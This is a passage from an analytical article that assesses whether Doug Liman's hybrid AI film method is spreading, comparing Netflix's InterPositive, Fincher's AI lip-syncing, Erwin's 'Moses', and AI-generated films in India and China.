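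Viewers of a documentary like the Lennon film expect the pictures to have some connection to what happened, so an invented image next to Lennon's real voice can feel like an intrusion. Viewers of a thriller already accept that a hotel may be a set in another country, and a generated terrace in Antigua is ordinary movie trickery of the same kind. The Lennon film's reception is more worrying for Liman where his own film is presented as a "true story", because a generated Zuckerberg mixes the real and the invented in much the same way that critics disliked at Cannes.

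## Whether other productions are adopting the method

Even a hit would threaten Hollywood's usual way of making films only if other producers copied Liman's method. Bordoloi expects them to, writing that it is "soon to become a trend, rather than a one-off" and that every production house is quietly experimenting with something similar. He gives no source for the claim about production houses, and outsiders can't check experiments that studios keep quiet.

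Many film-makers do use AI, but most of them use it for much smaller jobs than Liman does. Their productions fall roughly into three groups:

- Assisted: the crew films actors in real or conventionally made settings, and AI changes particular shots or does particular tasks.
- Hybrid: the crew films actors, and AI supplies most of what surrounds them.
- Fully generated: AI makes every image, including the people, although actors may provide voices or movements.

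*Killing Satoshi* is a hybrid, though a few of its shots go further if Deadline is right that the faces of Zuckerberg and the others were altered.

### The claim to be first

Acme's billing of the film as the first "fully-generated", studio-quality AI feature would be doubtful even if AI had made every image, because other film-makers made AI features earlier. American and British studios produced the first full-length AI-animated feature in 2024, according to The Business Standard. Wan reports in *China’s first AI generated animated film hits the big screen* that *The Reunion Journey*, a Chinese AI-animated feature about two giant pandas, had a test screening in Beijing on 20 December 2025. Liman started filming two months later.

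The claim is stronger if it means that AI made the settings around real actors, but another company has made a similar one. On 16 April, the day after TheWrap's set report, the AI company Luma (2026) and the producers Wonder Project announced a joint venture called Innovative Dreams. Its chief executive, the director Jon Erwin, said he believed it had the "industry's first final pixel, gen-AI-enabled, production-ready workflow applied at scale". "Final pixel" means images good enough to go straight into the finished work. Erwin filmed his biblical series *The Old Stories: Moses* in March, when Liman was also shooting, and viewers could watch it in May.

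*Moses* is a three-part series, so Liman's film may still be the first big-budget feature of this kind if no other is finished sooner. Nobody can judge whether the film is "studio-quality" until it comes out. Acme and Innovative Dreams both want to work for other film-makers, so each has a reason to word its claims in a way that makes it first at something.

### What Netflix bought

In the largest purchase so far, Netflix bought Ben Affleck's company InterPositive, which makes tools for assisted film-making, in March. The company had about a dozen employees, according to Bloomberg Government's *Netflix Acquires Ben Affleck-Founded AI Moviemaking Business* (2026), and designed its tool for films in post-production, not for creating new ones from scratch. Netflix did not disclose the price at first, but a regulatory filing later put it at $587 million, according to The Express Tribune's *Ben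 Affleck's AI venture lands $587m Netflix payday after surprise acquisition* (2026). That is nearly $50 million per employee, so Netflix presumably expects to use the tools on many productions.

Affleck said in a video quoted by Michigan Public (2026) that film-makers can use InterPositive's model to remove stunt wires, reframe a shot, change the lighting, improve a background or "get a shot you missed" once it has learned from the production's dailies, the raw footage from each day's shoot. TheWrap's *Netflix Acquires Ben Affleck’s AI Production Startup* says the model learns only from those dailies. TheWrap's later report from Liman's set describes a core model that InterPositive built from footage it shot itself and that each production then customises. The later account is more plausible, because one film's dailies are very little material for training a video model from scratch.

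Changing the lighting and replacing backgrounds are also the two main uses of Acme's software, so a Netflix director could probably use InterPositive's tools to make something closer to a hybrid film. But those tools work best when the crew has filmed a real place. A model trained on dailies from a grey room would have plenty of footage of Casey Affleck's face but none of Antigua.

Assisted use is spreading at Netflix. By July, about 300 of its titles had used generative AI, up from one experimental title a year earlier, according to *Netflix 斥资 5.87 亿美元收购本·阿弗莱克 AI 影视公司* (钟, 2026). The count doesn't show how much AI is in each title. The documentary *The American Experiment* has about 17 minutes of AI-enhanced footage, while Danny Boyle's Netflix drama *Ink*, about Rupert Murdoch, has "about 30 seconds" of AI images. Boyle used them to animate a couple of old photographs, according to *Danny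 Boyle Used AI for New Film 'Ink'* (Murphy, 2026). He also used AI to create mice, having been criticized for filming real chimpanzees in *28 Days Later*.

### Fincher keeps the sets and changes the lips

David Fincher used AI much more heavily in *The Further Mis-Adventures of Cliff Booth*, though still on footage he had shot. When an actor looked best in one take and said the line best in another, Fincher combined the picture from the first with the sound from the second, and AI adjusted the lips to match. About 5% of the film needed conventional re-recording of dialogue, which took the actors four or five days, according to Фильм Про's *Финчер раскрыл, как именно использовал ИИ в своём новом фильме*. AI did the rest of the matching. Fincher admitted a few shots were still imperfect.

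David Fincher wants to go further. In a November podcast interview, he imagined a shoot where the crew still builds the set by hand and the actors play the whole scene 20 or 25 times. AI would then correct the focus and remove any hair that crosses an eye, according to The A.V. Club's *David Fincher says AI is great for fixing all the imperfect humans*. It could also make close-ups from the existing footage, which would affect the lighting crew a little because they normally adjust the lamps when the camera moves in.

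Fincher's enthusiasm for AI is poor evidence that he, or anyone who works as he does, will start filming in a grey box. His plan protects set builders and lets software alter acting, while Liman's producers promise to do without most of the sets and leave the acting alone.

Fincher was criticized despite his restraint about sets. *Cliff Booth* got solid reviews at first, but viewers then complained about uncanny faces and obvious errors, according to Landymore (2026), in *David Fincher Considers Ending Career After Setting His Reputation on Fire*. The film-maker and critic Patrick Tomasso called it "some of the most blatant and egregious AI use" he had seen in a studio film. Fincher rejected the idea that AI is "hurting cinema", according to The Playlist's *David Fincher Says A.I. Isn't "Hurting Cinema"* (2026). A director who expects this reaction to any use of AI might use as much as he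 likes, but a studio is more likely to be careful.

### *Moses*, the closest relative

Erwin's work is the best evidence that hybrid film-making is spreading. His use of AI grew from 70 generated scenes in the first season of his Amazon series *House of David* to 400 shots in the second, according to the Miami Herald's *Why 'House of David' director thinks AI can save Hollywood jobs*. For the three-episode series *Moses*, with Ben Kingsley in the title role, he used AI to generate much of the architecture and desert. Erwin had the idea over Christmas, and Amazon approved the series in January after he made a four-minute trailer entirely with AI. He filmed the episodes in one week with a crew of 100.

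Liman's 20 days sound slow by comparison, but Erwin used a different method. He put his actors in front of an LED wall showing environments that his team could make in three or four days instead of ten weeks and change during filming. Kingsley reacted to the Red Sea rising on the screens around him. AI added carvings to cardboard boxes to make palace columns and turned 20 extras into a crowd of hundreds. Erwin also used AI to make Kingsley look younger, which seems at odds with his statement that the actor's face is "always real".

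Because the wall lit the actors, Erwin had much less need to relight them afterwards. The makers of *MythOS*, a short film that combines green-screen actors with AI backgrounds, also settled the lighting early. They finished the backgrounds before the shoot so that they could light the actors to match, according to Adobe's *Sundance Dispatch* (2026), a promotional article by a company that sells AI tools. Liman left the lighting for post-production, and no other production appears to have copied him.

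Acme may not benefit even if hybrid films become common. Innovative Dreams offers its stage and tools to other studios, plans to train film-makers and has backing from Amazon's cloud-computing business. Amazon also owns a streaming service that can show the finished films, whereas Acme still has to find a distributor for its first film.

Amazon has had setbacks too. This spring it announced three projects for a fund that supports film-makers who use generative AI. The animator Jorge R. Gutierrez, who was behind one of them, apologised and withdrew two days later after a wave of online abuse, according to TheWrap's *Hollywood’s AI Appetite Has Sped Up*.

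### Runway and Sora

Two earlier attempts to bring AI into the big studios went badly. In one, Lionsgate agreed in 2024 to let Runway, which makes generative video models, train a model on the studio's film and television library. A year later TheWrap reported that the library was too small to train the model and that it was unclear whether the studio's rights covered everything in it, including actors' likenesses. Lionsgate said it was pleased with the partnership.

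In December 2025, Disney agreed to license more than 200 characters for Sora, OpenAI's app for turning written prompts into short videos, but OpenAI closed the app a few months later. In its set report, TheWrap cited both cases as signs that AI has so far done better in Hollywood as an assistant than as a replacement for creative work.

The Sora and Runway partnerships are weak evidence against Liman's method because neither involved filming actors on a stage and generating a set around them. People used Sora mostly to make clips for social media, and Runway had difficulty building a model from one studio's old films. The partnerships are more useful as a reason to be cautious about announcements, since both seemed much more important when the companies announced them than they did a year later.

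### Plans, shoots and finished films

Acme told TheWrap in April that it had ten projects in its pipeline, was building a studio in New York and planned others in Vancouver and Spain. Bordoloi also mentions two television series. Neither article gives a title, director or shooting date for any of these productions, and there is no report that Acme has begun filming a second production.

The new studios are a little puzzling. If each of the ten films took 20 days to shoot, the London stage could handle them all in

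10 × 20 = 200 days,

or 40 working weeks. Post-production would take far longer. At 30 weeks per film, one team of 55 AI artists would need 300 weeks, almost six years. To finish all ten films in a year, Acme would need about 320 artists. It is short of people and software, not grey rooms. New studios would make more sense as offices for those artists, or as a way for clients to claim local tax incentives, which all three places offer.

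Bordoloi's other two examples of a trend are equally weak. He writes that Steven Soderbergh is "reportedly planning" to use AI in a film about the Spanish-American War. Soderbergh might use it for whole battles or only for smoke on the horizon, and the critics' reaction to his Lennon documentary might affect his choice. Bordoloi also writes that the effects company DNEG is "pivoting heavily" towards AI. Its sister company Brahma bought Metaphysic, whose software made Tom Hanks look younger in *Here*, but an effects company can use AI to do its existing work faster without any director giving up real sets.

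The table separates what people have announced from what they have filmed or finished.

| Production | Use of AI | Stage reached by 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| *Ink* | Assisted | Finished, festival premieres in September |
| *Cliff Booth* | Assisted | Finished, reviewed in November |
| *House of David*, second season | Assisted, with many generated shots | Released |
| *MythOS* (short) | Hybrid | Finished |
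| *The Old Stories: Moses* | Hybrid | Released in May |
| *Killing Satoshi* | Hybrid | Filmed, no release date |
| Acme's ten other projects | Presumably hybrid | Announced |
| Soderbergh's war film | Unknown | Reportedly planned |
| *Mahabharat: Ek Dharmayudh* (Indian series) | Fully generated | Released in October 2025 |
| *Sanxingdui* (Chinese feature) | Fully generated | Released in October |

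Not counting announcements, the only substantial hybrid productions are *Moses* and *Killing Satoshi*. Studios could have others they haven't disclosed, and the backlash against Gutierrez and Fincher gives them a reason to say nothing.

### India and China went further

Indian studios face fewer restrictions on AI than studios in Hollywood, where SAG-AFTRA's contract limits changes to actors' performances and the Directors Guild's contract requires studios to consult the director before using AI for creative decisions. The Business Standard reports that Indian companies are making whole films and series with AI. The talent agency Collective Artists Network plans eight titles about Hindu deities. The production company Abundantia, which is investing in an $11 million AI studio, expects AI-generated or AI-assisted work to bring in a third of its revenue within three years.

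Collective still uses actors, who wear suits with sensors that record their movements while smartphones record their facial expressions. The software applies both to AI-generated characters, so the audience never sees the actors. Casey Affleck would be unlikely to accept that, and the American unions would fight it. Collective has skipped the grey box stage entirely, which suggests that hybrid films are partly a compromise for an industry with famous actors and strong unions.

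The results have been mixed. *Mahabharat* had at least 26.5 million views, but its rating on the film site IMDb was 1.4 out of 10. An executive at JioStar, which streams the series, told TheWrap that audiences hadn't connected with it but that "Indian consumers kind of don't care" whether something is AI. They may not object to AI in principle, but some reviewers complained about bad lip-syncing and unnatural-looking characters, which are faults of the technology. The AI-altered Tamil release of *Raanjhanaa* did better, selling 35% of available tickets in its first month at India's largest cinema chain, 12 percentage points above the chain's average for the year. Eros, which owns the film, is now reviewing 3,000 older titles for similar treatment. That is an easier business than making new AI films, because people already know the stories and stars.

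China's *Sanxingdui*, a 90-minute AI-generated science-fiction film, flopped in cinemas. Bona Film Group made it with video tools from ByteDance, and regulators classed it as animation because they had no category for AI, according to Caixin's *Bona Film Wins Approval for China’s First AI Movie in Theaters* (2026). *China's first AI-generated film to get a theatrical release flops* (Ganglani, 2026) reports that it cost $1.5 million and took about $180,000 in its first days. If cinemas kept half, Bona had recovered about 6% of its money by then. A crude look doesn't always keep Chinese audiences away. Months earlier, online ridicule had helped a humble film called *Niu Lai* make almost $10 million in sales, according to *China’s First AI Feature Flops At The Chinese Box Office* (Lang, 2026).

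### An early film or an exception

In the eight months since TheWrap's report, nobody has announced that they are shooting a feature Liman's way. His supporters can reasonably say that it is too soon, because a producer who read about the grey box in April would normally need two or three years to write, finance, shoot and finish a film. But speed is supposed to be one of the method's main advantages, and Erwin went from an idea to a released series in less than five months. Producers may sensibly be waiting to see whether *Killing Satoshi* sells, but that would mean the tour alone didn't convince the studio heads who visited the stage.

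Netflix is the main evidence that a preference for smaller uses of AI will last. It spent $587 million on tools for improving filmed footage and has already used generative AI on hundreds of titles. Even some AI companies are limiting how they use the technology. Arcana Labs has optioned an animated feature, *The Furry Wild West*, for which artists will design the characters, settings and shots, and AI will add the movement between their still pictures, according to *AI Studio Arcana Labs to Produce Family Animated Feature* (Cheng, 2026).

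But that preference can shift without an announced change of policy. *House of David* went from 70 generated scenes to 400 generated shots, and then Erwin made a series with AI scenery almost throughout. If Netflix's directors find that replacing one background works well, some will replace more. Hybrid film-making seems more likely to spread gradually like this than through many productions hiring Acme at once, and it would probably keep more real sets and lighting than Liman did.

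The method may also spread unevenly across genres. *House of David*, *Moses*, *Mahabharat* and *Sanxingdui* are all biblical, mythological or science-fiction stories. Such stories can include events that no crew could film for real, such as the parting of the Red Sea, and few viewers have firm ideas about how a pharaoh's palace should look. *Killing Satoshi*, by contrast, is a thriller set in the present, in places like Las Vegas that many viewers have visited. The software has to depict those places more accurately, and a producer who needs only a few of them can still send a crew to film there.
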